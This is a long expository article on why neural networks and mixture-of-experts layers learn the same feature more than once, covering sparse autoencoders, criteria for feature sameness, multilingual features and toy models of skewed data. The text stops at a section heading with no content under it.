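# Duplicated features: how separate networks and experts learn the same feature several times, and what it costs

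## Background on features, experts and capacity

Feature duplication occurs when separate neural networks, or separate parts of the same network, learn the same property of the input. Suppose an engineer trains one image network mostly on daylight photographs of dogs and another mostly on photographs taken at night. Each network learns its own dog detector. The first may respond to fur color and sharp outlines, and the second to a silhouette and bright reflections from the eyes. If the engineer then joins the networks into one system, that system stores two dog detectors.

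Real collections of photographs are at least as lopsided as the ones in this example. In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) estimated that low-light images make up 1.34 percent of PASCAL VOC, 0.23 percent of Microsoft COCO and 0.03 percent of ImageNet, three public data sets widely used in object recognition. They assembled 7,363 low-light photographs, 801 of them in the class "dog", and compared how recognition methods handled these and bright images. They concluded that darkness changes features too deeply for a simple brightness correction to undo. It is therefore plausible that a network trained on night photographs would learn a different detector from one trained on bright photographs, but this does not prove that a combined system would keep both.

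*Learning More Generalized Experts by Merging Experts in Mixture-of-Experts* (Park, 2024) proposes that such copies arise when a feature varies a lot and the training data are skewed, and that they use up capacity. This raises the questions of when a system learns a feature more than once and whether the second copy is wasted. The night detector might add nothing, or it might catch dogs that the day detector misses.

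### Features and how networks encode them

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on examples. A layer's outputs for one input are called its activations. In a layer with m neurons, they form a list of m numbers, which is a point in a space with m dimensions.

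A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and uses, such as "wheel" in a photograph or "past tense" in a sentence. One feature can have several appearances. For example, a wheel looks like a circle from the side and a narrow upright shape from the front. The term is hard to define precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture of cat and car. The second, any property that people understand, would exclude properties nobody has named, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may rely on. The paper loosely settles on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This definition also doesn't determine whether "dog"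 is one feature or two, because a large enough network might dedicate one neuron to all dogs, or one to dogs by day and another to dogs by night.

A network's internal representation of a feature is the pattern it uses to encode that feature. In the simplest case, this is a single neuron that fires when the feature is present. More often, a group of neurons encodes the feature as a direction in activation space. In a layer of two neurons, the day network might encode "dog" along the direction (1, 0), which uses only the first neuron, and the night network along (0.6, 0.8). A "dog" feature of strength 5 then produces the activations (5, 0) in the day network and (3, 4) in the night network. A neuron in the night network's next layer, with incoming weights 0.6 and 0.8, recovers the strength by computing 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Both networks hold the same information, but comparing their first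 neurons would not show this.

Researchers call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activations as approximately the sum, over all features, of each feature's value times its direction. A feature may be something like "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". The hypothesis does not cover every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

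Two networks can represent the same feature with different directions, largely because their starting weights are random. The randomness is needed because if all neurons in a layer started out identical, they would all perform the same computation, and the layer would behave as if it had only one neuron, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains. But it also means that chance determines which neuron learns to detect dogs. Swapping two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) illustrate in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that when the starting weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at any reordering of the same network. Some layers allow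 more changes than reordering. In word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, no individual coordinate is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a random linear transformation to the embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

Reordering and rotation are fairly mild differences, since a good comparison can correct for them. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found differences that such a comparison can't remove. They trained tiny networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. With two hidden neurons, random starts led to six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. They measured how similar each solution's activations were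 for every pair of inputs, and these similarities were almost uncorrelated between the families. When networks had more neurons than they needed, even those that computed exactly the same function could differ that much.

Theiss and colleagues traced this freedom to three basic changes: adding a feature, rescaling one and duplicating one. To duplicate a feature, we can replace a neuron whose outgoing weight is 1 with two neurons that have the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The output stays the same for every input, but the network uses one more neuron. Their proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer. They show that a network can contain exact copies without any change in its output, but not how often training produces such copies in large models.

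Separate networks still learn related things. Networks trained on the same data from different starting points have weights that are far apart but express similar functions, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023). Elhage and colleagues also cite several studies that found analogous neurons, which respond to the same properties, in different networks. Duplication depends on features recurring across networks while their encodings differ.

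### Mixtures of experts

A single model can also learn the same feature more than once. This is most likely in a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer made of several subnetworks, called experts, of which only a few process each input. Li and Rothermel (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, describe the design as standard in large language models. In these models, the layer receives one token at a time, which is a word or piece of a word represented as a vector x.

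*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A small component called the router uses learned weights to give every expert a score for the token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest numbers, multiplies each expert's output by its number and adds up the results. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), where E₁ and E₂ are the first two experts. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which introduced the sparse version of the layer, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) dropped the unselected experts before the softmax, so that the remaining weights sum to one (0.73 and 0.27 in this example).

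Some models add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores and is meant to hold what all the other experts would need. The model Wang and colleagues trained has 127 ordinary experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. Eight are active per token, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2, and notes that all of them must be held in memory although few run at a time. A duplicated feature therefore takes up memory even when its expert is idle.

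An expert learns only from the inputs that the router sends it. Training changes a weight according to its effect on the error, so an input doesn't change the weights of experts that the router didn't choose for it, because they contributed nothing to the output. Shazeer and colleagues calculate that if the router chooses k of n experts for each example, each expert receives about kb/n examples from a batch of b. One of their models had 256 experts with four active, so each expert received one example in 64 on average.

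In an image model with a mixture-of-experts layer, the router might send photos of dogs in daylight to one expert and photos of dogs at night to another. Neither expert then trains on the other's examples, and neither can use the other's dog detector, because the layer adds up only the outputs of the experts selected for each input. Both have to learn to detect dogs, unless an earlier layer that processes all inputs already provides that feature.

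Training has to encourage a router to use all its experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router kept choosing the same few, and the imbalance reinforced itself because the favored experts trained faster and were then chosen even more. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes the same collapse and the standard remedy, an extra term in the training error called the load-balancing loss. Apart from a constant that sets its strength, the term is n times the sum of fᵢ × pᵢ over all n experts, where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. The value is 1 when the spread is perfectly even and n when every token goes to one expert with full probability, so training pushes the router away from relying on a single expert.

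The load-balancing loss may encourage duplicated features. Wang and colleagues observe that if the training software computes this loss over only a few documents at a time, it pushes tokens from the same document toward many different experts. Those experts then receive closely related text, so they probably need some of the same features.

Engineers also build mixtures from separately trained experts, which comes close to the original dog example. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained one expert each for math, code, tool use and safety. They combined these four with a frozen expert that preserves the original model, averaged the parts that all experts share, and then trained only the router. The new experts all began from the same pretrained weights, and each trained on general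 instruction data as well as data for its specialty. They therefore started with identical features, and training the router cannot remove any they still have in common, because it doesn't change the experts' weights. The merged model still scored 49.1 across 19 benchmarks, against 50.5 for a single model that went through the main training stages again on all the data. The comparison somewhat favors the mixture, which has room for duplicate features because it has five sets of expert weights where the retrained model has one.

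### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Duplicated features are hard to count because many neurons respond to several unrelated features. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Shi and colleagues give a minimal case, in which a single number h stores two on-off features as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means that the first feature is present, and a negative value means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in 0.25 percent of inputs if each feature occurs independently in 5 percent of them.

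Networks benefit from storing more features than they have dimensions when those features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

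Researchers separate such overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) applied several kinds of SAE to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations at the layer studied have 768 dimensions. The standard dictionary had 24,576 entries, 32 for each dimension. In the baseline SAE, the encoder scores every entry for each activation vector and keeps only the k highest scores. Each entry also has a decoder vector, which is its direction in activation space. The SAE adds up the decoder vectors of those k entries, weighted by their scores, and training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original activations.

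A sparse autoencoder can reveal duplicated features in a network, but it can also contain duplicates of its own. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary among experts to save computation, with a router that sends each activation vector to just one expert. They expected some experts to learn the same features, because no division of features into groups can put every pair that ever occurs together in the same group. The dictionary can also misrepresent the network's features. Shi and colleagues warn that it can break one feature into several entries, and they cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained ones. Two similar entries are therefore a reason to look for two copies in the network, but not proof that both exist.

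### Three ways to count capacity

Capacity is how many distinct features or facts a system can hold, though Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called capacity. Three units matter most for duplicated features. Slots are places for a feature, such as neurons or dictionary entries, so a second dog detector fills another slot. Dimensions are the independent directions in a layer's activation space, and features in superposition can each use a fraction of one. Bits measure how much information a system can store at a given numerical precision.

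How much capacity a duplicated feature appears to use can depend on whether capacity is measured in neurons, dimensions or bits. If two neurons in one layer always fire together at the same strength, the copy takes up a second neuron, but their activity varies along only one dimension and the second neuron adds no bits of information about the input. If the two neurons are in separate experts, the dimension count changes because each expert has its own activation space. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) therefore calculates the total dimensions of its small models as the number of experts times the dimensions of each. By that measure, two dog detectors in separate experts use dimensions in both.

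## When two learned features count as the same feature

Before calling a second dog detector wasteful, we have to decide whether it detects the same feature as the first. Researchers compare learned features by their direction, the inputs that activate them, their effect on the output, and what they mean to a human reader. These criteria often agree, but two detectors can count as copies by one and as different features by another.

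### Four criteria of sameness

Under the geometric criterion, two units encode the same feature if they have the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This comparison is only meaningful within one activation space. The day network's dog direction (1, 0) and the night network's (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but that number is meaningless because the two networks' coordinates belong to different neurons. Experts in one layer are an intermediate case. They have separate internal neurons, but the layer adds up their outputs, so we can compare what each expert's dog detector contributes to the sum.

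The functional criterion counts two units as the same feature if they respond to the same inputs at proportional strengths, whatever their directions. This works across networks, but the result depends on which inputs are used. On a collection of daylight photographs, a daytime dog detector and a general dog detector look identical.

The causal criterion compares the units' effects on the output. Researchers usually measure an effect by ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero and recording how the output changes. Under the semantic criterion, two units match if a person would describe them the same way. The result depends on how detailed the description is. For example, "dog" fits both a dog detector and a detector of dogs at night, but "dog at night" fits only the second.

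In easy cases the criteria agree. For *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small. One entry in a dictionary of 768 and one in a dictionary of 1,536 had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Both activated strongly on the word "with" and made similar next words more likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study of these autoencoders, found that cosine similarities above 0.5 predicted similarity of activations well, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect fit).

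The criteria gave different answers in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which studied how autoencoders represent the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". One dictionary entry matched this direction and activated on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A different entry, which activated on variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its cosine similarity to the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main entry's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main entry.

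Chanin and colleagues then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct first letter over the incorrect ones. Ablating the "short" entry had a far larger effect on this preference than ablating any other entry. After they removed the probe's direction from the entry, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So on this word the "short" entry does the job that the main entry does on other words, although the two differ in direction, in the inputs that activate them and in how a person would describe them.

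Two features can also activate on the same examples but have different decoder directions. Bussmann and Leask combined entries from several autoencoders into one dictionary and retrained only the decoder vectors, so each entry still activated on exactly the same examples as before. After retraining, one entry's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.73 with its original direction, though it still promoted largely the same next words.

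### Duplicates within a stated system

A unit is a duplicate if another unit in the same system encodes the same feature according to the stated criterion. For the functional and causal criteria, we also have to state which inputs we compare the units on and how much difference we tolerate.

The day and night networks each have one dog detector, so neither contains a duplicate. Once an engineer joins them, the combined system has a duplicate by the semantic criterion, although neither detector has changed. A dictionary and the network it describes also count as separate systems, so duplicates in one don't imply duplicates in the other.

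*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines feature duplication as several dictionary entries encoding the same or similar concepts. The definition is semantic, but the survey recommends a geometric test, which looks for decoder vectors with high cosine similarity. Joint activation serves as supporting evidence, because duplicates tend to activate together.

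Joint activation doesn't reliably identify duplicate features in separate experts. If the router sends each photograph to only one expert, two dog detectors in different experts never activate together, even if they are exact copies. To compare them by function, we would have to run both experts on the same photographs, regardless of where the router would send them.

### What resembles duplication

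Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues cite an entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, which became three entries in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday entry in their smallest dictionary that split into individual days in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The weekday entry's direction was close to the average of the days' directions. The entries for Monday and Tuesday are related in direction and meaning, but neither can replace the other because they activate on different words.

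Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by training a classifier on k dictionary entries and then adding one more. If accuracy jumps, the added entry covers cases that the others missed. For "starts with L", accuracy rose sharply between one entry and two, because one entry responded to the lowercase letter and the other to the uppercase letter. An exact duplicate would not cause such a jump, because it would add no new information.

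Larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could use six entries, with two active for each colored shape, while a large one could use nine entries such as "blue square", with one active at a time. Autoencoder training typically penalizes activity, so it favors the nine entries even though they take up more slots and add no information.

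Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the 49,152-entry dictionary. It represented an entry for Albert Einstein as a mixture of components that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The Einstein entry is partly redundant with an entry for scientists but doesn't duplicate it, because most texts about scientists don't mention Einstein. These mixtures are incomplete descriptions, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

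Feature absorption arises when one feature occurs only together with a broader one. This happened with "short", which always occurs with "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four entries recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did. The entry for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 became the sum of both directions.

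This arrangement lowers the training penalty. Suppose every decoder vector has length 1 and both features are present at strength 1. Two separate entries need a total activation of 2. A single entry that points along the sum of the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the activations equally well. The dictionary now stores the direction of feature 0 in two entries, but the network in this example encodes it only once, so the repetition comes from the autoencoder.

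A feature spread over several neurons can look like several copies. Suppose a layer encodes "dog" along (0.6, 0.8) and "cat" along (0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to dogs, but the next layer needs both to tell dogs from cats. If the first neuron's activation is 3, the image could show a dog at strength 5 or a cat at strength 3.75. The second neuron's activation distinguishes the two cases, because it is 4 for the dog and 2.25 for the cat. If the layer used these two neurons only for dogs, either one would be enough and the other would be a duplicate.

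Finally, two different features may occur together. If every leash in a collection of photographs is attached to a dog, a leash detector and a dog detector activate on the same images and pass the functional test. A photograph of a leash on a hook, without a dog, would separate them. Real data sets may contain few such photographs, so matching activations are weak evidence that two detectors have learned the same feature unless the inputs include cases where only one of the candidate features is present.

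### Stitching small and large dictionaries together

A larger dictionary may contain copies, splits and entirely new features, so Bussmann and Leask looked for a way to sort its entries. For each entry in the 1,536-entry dictionary, they found the most similar decoder vector in the 768-entry dictionary. They called the entry novel if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or lower and a reconstruction feature if it was higher, and described the cutoff as somewhat arbitrary. This gave 657 novel entries and 879 reconstruction features.

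They then added each entry to the small dictionary, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the entry carries new information and rise if the small dictionary already covers the feature, because the feature then counts twice. For example, if the true strength along some direction is 5 and the small dictionary reconstructs 4.8, the squared error is 0.04. Adding a second entry that also contributes 4.8 raises the total to 9.6 and the squared error to about 21.

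Of the 657 entries that the geometric sorting classed as novel, 628 reduced the small dictionary's error when added to it, so the two methods largely agreed on these entries. Adding all 657 together reduced the error by almost 10 percent. One of the novel entries activated on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the small dictionary was an entry for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of 0.35. The small dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on texts that activated the "make sure" entry than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

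The match was worse for the 879 reconstruction features, of which 598 raised the error as expected and 281 lowered it. In total, geometry did not match the effect on the error for 310 of the 1,536 entries, or 20 percent. This is not surprising, because a decoder vector determines what an entry adds to the reconstruction but not when it activates, so two entries can share a direction and still cover different inputs. In the toy model of absorption, the combined entry has a cosine of 0.71 with the entry for feature 0, so it would just pass the cutoff, even though the two never activate together.

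When entries in the two dictionaries overlap, they can be swapped but not simply added. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of entries, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity was above the cutoff, and then swapped whole groups of linked entries. A swap might replace one entry in the small dictionary with two narrower ones, or several entries with a combination. The swaps reduced the average number of entries active per input, because the larger dictionary represents similar information more sparsely.

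The swaps are closer to a test of spare capacity than cosine similarity is, because they check whether one group of dictionary entries can replace another. But they apply only to dictionaries, not to the network's own neurons.

### Rotated copies of one detector

Image networks contain families of neurons that are hard to classify as copies or as separate features. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet. The network has ten curve detectors that are rotated versions of each other. It also has circle detectors of different sizes, color detectors for different hues, and pairs of dog-snout detectors that mirror each other.

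Researchers can check such a family by rotating an image that activates one curve detector and seeing whether the others respond as expected. If the ten orientations are evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees should shift each detector's activation to its neighbor. Mathematicians call this property equivariance and write it as f(g · x) = g · f(x), where x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten activations and g is the rotation. Rotating the image and then reading the activations gives the same result as reading them first and then moving each one a place along the list. Olah and colleagues note that the match is only approximate in practice.

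Later layers treat the ten detectors differently, so labeling them all "curve" does not mean that the network has learned one feature ten times. A curve detector in one layer excites the detector with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. Circle detectors combine curves of different orientations. A single neuron that responded equally to every curve would lose the orientation information that these later neurons use.

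The ten detectors repeat one pattern of incoming weights, rotated to match each detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program. Engineers can build a network that stores the pattern once and generates the rotated versions from it. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 16 forced rotations for half of its neurons. It learned similar families, including curve detectors, though they didn't tune it and its accuracy was "abysmal". This design reduces the number of separate weights to learn, but the network still needs a neuron for each orientation.

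The same network also has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later neuron combines them into a detector for dog heads facing either way. This general detector depends on the two specific ones, so they are still necessary. A day detector and a night detector could likewise be inputs to a general dog detector.

### Features shared across languages

Words that mean the same thing in different languages raise a similar problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, investigated whether Claude contains something like a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude", or a core shared across languages. Its researchers found features common to English, French and Chinese.

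To measure how multilingual features are at each layer, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They extracted features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the activations at one layer and predicts the outputs of that layer and later ones. For each feature, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and turned the counts into shares p₁ to p₅. The feature's multilingual score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by its maximum value, log 5. The score is 1 for a feature active equally often in all five languages, 0.43 for one whose activity is split equally between two, and 0 for one active in a single language.

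In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The pattern held when English made up 20 percent of the training data, and also when it made up 90 percent and each of the other languages only 2.5 percent. A model trained without English showed the same pattern. The four-layer models did not, which suggests that a network needs a certain depth to develop shared features in its middle layers.

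The language-specific features in the early and late layers are not necessarily duplicates, because early layers have to recognize different words and late layers have to produce them. Harrasse and colleagues could replace one output language with another by changing a small set of frequently active features near the output. A feature that makes the model answer in French has a different effect from one that makes it answer in German, even if both answers mean the same thing.

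The multilingual score alone can't identify duplicates. A feature that activates only on French text might be a French copy of a "dog" feature, or it might represent a French spelling pattern with no German counterpart. Both would score 0. To find a duplicate, we would have to pair the French feature with a German one and check whether a single shared feature could replace both.

### Replacement as the test of wasted capacity

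Park describes experts that learn "the same meaning differently", which defines sameness by meaning. Features that are the same in this sense don't necessarily waste capacity. The ten curve detectors all detect curves, and "Monday" and "Tuesday" are both weekdays, but merging either group would lose information. A copy is redundant only if one unit could replace both. Testing this requires a stricter version of the causal criterion, in which we replace the two units with one, adjust its connections, and check that the output stays nearly the same on all the inputs that matter.

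Ablation alone cannot establish whether a feature is redundant. Barez and colleagues note that if removing a feature fails to remove the concept from the model's responses, the model may be expressing the concept through redundant features. But a feature can also be redundant when removing it has a large effect. In the earlier example, one neuron was divided into two with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For an activation of 5, they contribute 1.5 and 3.5 to the next layer. Removing the second neuron cuts the total from 5 to 1.5, so it appears important. But raising the first neuron's outgoing weight to 1 returns the total to 5, so the second neuron was redundant.

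For the dog detectors, the answer depends on what a single neuron can compute. Suppose the day detector fires when fur color and sharp outlines are both present, and the night detector fires when a silhouette and eye reflections are both present. A single neuron would need weights a, b, c and d for these four cues, in that order, and a threshold t. To detect dogs by day and by night, it needs a + b > t and c + d > t, so a + b + c + d > 2t.

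Now suppose that neither fur color with a silhouette nor sharp outlines with eye reflections is enough to indicate a dog. Then a + c and b + d must each be at most t, so the four weights can total at most 2t. This contradicts the earlier requirements, so no single neuron reading these cues can replace both detectors. But if any two of the four cues are enough, one neuron with equal weights and a suitable threshold can replace both, leaving the second slot spare.

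An expert contains many neurons, so it may combine the cues where a single neuron can't. It would still need neurons for both sets of cues, and these might take up as many slots as the two original detectors. Replacing both detectors with one also requires that later layers don't use the difference between day and night. If the system uses the night detector to adjust for darkness elsewhere in the image, a general dog detector would not adequately replace it, even if it found every dog.

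## How one feature comes to be learned as several

Park attributes duplicated features to the data that each learner sees. He argues that when a feature's appearance varies widely, as a dog's does between noon and midnight, and the training data are also skewed, the examples look like samples from several distributions instead of one. A learner that sees mainly one appearance then has little chance to learn what all the appearances have in common. Separate experts therefore keep separate versions of the feature, and the extra versions use capacity that could have held something else. Park adds that when experts encode a feature differently, the model has more trouble combining it with other features.

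### A toy model of variation and skew

A small calculation, which does not come from Park or any other source, shows how variation and skew work together. Suppose a feature appears in two forms, f + av and f − av, where f and v are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The vector f is what the forms share, such as the shape of a dog, and v is what distinguishes them, such as the lighting. The number a sets how much the forms differ.

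Two learners each take the average of their examples as their direction for the feature. For one learner, a share p of the examples have the first form and the rest have the second. For the other learner, the shares are reversed. Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for balanced data and 1 if each learner gets only one form. The two averages are f + sav and f − sav, and their cosine similarity is (1 − s²a²) / (1 + s²a²).

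| Difference between the forms (a) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In this model, the similarity depends only on the product of s and a, so the two learners arrive at the same direction if either the variation or the skew is zero. If the forms barely differ, even a 95 percent skew has almost no effect.

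The resulting detectors are duplicates, since both detect the same feature. For a = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the first learner's detector gives 1.225 for its familiar form and 0.775 for the other. A single detector along f would give 1 for both forms, and it could replace the two detectors as long as later layers don't depend on which form was present.

Averaging is a crude way to learn, though. Suppose each learner instead trains a linear detector to output 1 for both forms. The direction f does this perfectly at any skew, as long as the learner sees some examples of each form. If the weights start at zero, the first training step still points along the average, because the more frequent form contributes most of the error. Later steps correct this, but for a = 0.5 and p = 0.95 the last part of the error shrinks about 31 times more slowly than the first. Skew therefore delays learning f, but prevents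 it only if training stops too early or one form is missing altogether.

The model also leaves out other features that could interfere, random starting weights and a router. Both learners use the same coordinates, unlike separately trained networks. Because each learner has only one direction, the model cannot show a single network learning two detectors.

### The same facts in two languages

The closest experimental test of Park's premises uses languages instead of lighting. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two synthetic languages that shared names, cities and years but no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The researchers then tested whether a model that had seen a fact in only one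 language could complete it in the other.

The models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language they were trained on them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. To find out why, Blum and colleagues measured how similar a model's activations were for the same fact in the two languages, relative to their similarity within one language. This score correlated with accuracy across languages at 0.97. Models could transfer a fact if they encoded it the same way in both languages, but not if they had a separate version for each. The two kinds of model diverged early in training, when the weaker ones went through a phase when their activations were more similar for sentences in the same language than for sentences with the same meaning.

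The amount of variation in appearance only partly explains why a model learns separate versions of a feature. Blum and colleagues propose that separate versions develop when a model learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts. This is more likely if the language is easy to recognize and if knowing it helps to predict the answer. In their standard setup, almost every word identified the language. They made recognition harder by feeding some models single characters instead of whole words, and concluded from their experiments that both conditions matter. Day and night photographs would meet the first condition, since brightness is among the easiest properties of an image to detect.

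Large language models can also represent a fact in a common form despite very different wording. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) considers whether a model represents "capital of Canada" as a vector for Ottawa plus a vector for English, and the Dutch phrase as the same Ottawa vector plus one for Dutch, which closely resembles f ± av. The paper tested this by blending the activations for the two phrases in various proportions. The model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, as expected if the Ottawa vector was the same in both. Later layers could then read the common vector, however different the wording.

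Earlier layers may also remove much of the variation. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that languages were most alike in the middle layers of two large language models, as Harrasse and colleagues found in their small models. An expert in a middle layer may therefore receive inputs that have lost many of their superficial differences. Whether Park's premise of wide variation holds depends on the layer, and is hard to judge from the raw photographs or sentences.

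The evidence on skew from Blum and colleagues is more favorable to Park. In their original data, a birth year such as 1911 might by chance occur more often in one language than in the other. They made a balanced version by adding new facts until every year and city was equally common in both languages. They also made an imbalanced version by adding the same number of new facts, each in the language where its answer was already more common. Accuracy across languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the models didn't need matched examples to develop a shared feature.

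Each language made up half of the original data in this experiment, and the skew was in which answers went with which language. By analogy, a collection with equal numbers of day and night photographs could still produce two dog detectors if the day photographs showed mostly poodles and the night photographs mostly huskies. A shortage of night photographs might do less harm if both sets showed the same mix of breeds.

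Real models provide some evidence that scarcity alone doesn't prevent sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B, an openly documented language model, through its training. Whether the model could recall a fact, in any language, depended mainly on how often the fact occurred. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in languages other than English, mainly through transfer from English and especially when the facts involved named entities. Names often look alike across languages, so the appearance may vary little in these cases.

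### The race between shared and separate pathways

A learner may also find the common form because weights that serve many tasks learn faster. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derived this for gated deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, but whose gates turn pathways on and off for each input. The researchers chose the gates instead of having the network learn them.

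The main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, which gives M² possible routes through the network. The network has to perform the same mapping on every route, and it could do this with a separate middle pathway for each route or a single pathway shared by all of them. The weights of a shared pathway improve with every example, while those of a separate pathway improve only with examples from its own route.

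Saxe and colleagues found that when P routes share a middle pathway, the weights in the middle learn at a rate proportional to P/M², and those at either end at a rate proportional to √P/M². With M = 10, a pathway shared by all 100 routes therefore has a rate factor of 1 in the middle, compared with 0.01 for a separate pathway. If a network contains both kinds, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the separate ones have learned much. Saxe and colleagues call this a race and conclude that training has a built-in bias toward shared representations.

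The bias is reliable only if the training data connect the routes well enough. When each kind of input occurred with only a few kinds of output, the race didn't strongly favor sharing, and the network did poorly on combinations that were missing from training. Shared pathways began to win reliably when each input occurred with about 40 percent of the outputs. Saxe and colleagues found roughly the same threshold with real images, using rotated handwritten digits and rotated CIFAR-10 photographs. Below that threshold, patchy data can lead to separate versions, according to both their theory and Park.

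Whether a network duplicates features can also depend on its starting weights. When these were small, the network developed a common representation for all kinds of input. When they were large, it learned the training routes just as well but kept a different representation for each kind of input, and it failed on new combinations. Park's explanation doesn't account for this difference between networks with identical data.

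The race requires a pathway that all the examples can use, so it may never take place in a mixture of experts, where the day and night experts each train only on their own photographs. But the router might start to send night photographs to the day expert. In the toy model with a = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the day expert's detector responds to the night form at 63 percent of its usual strength, so it would have a head start. Separate experts therefore keep separate versions only while the router sends day and night photographs to different experts and no layer that processes every photograph supplies the feature.

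### Park's experiments

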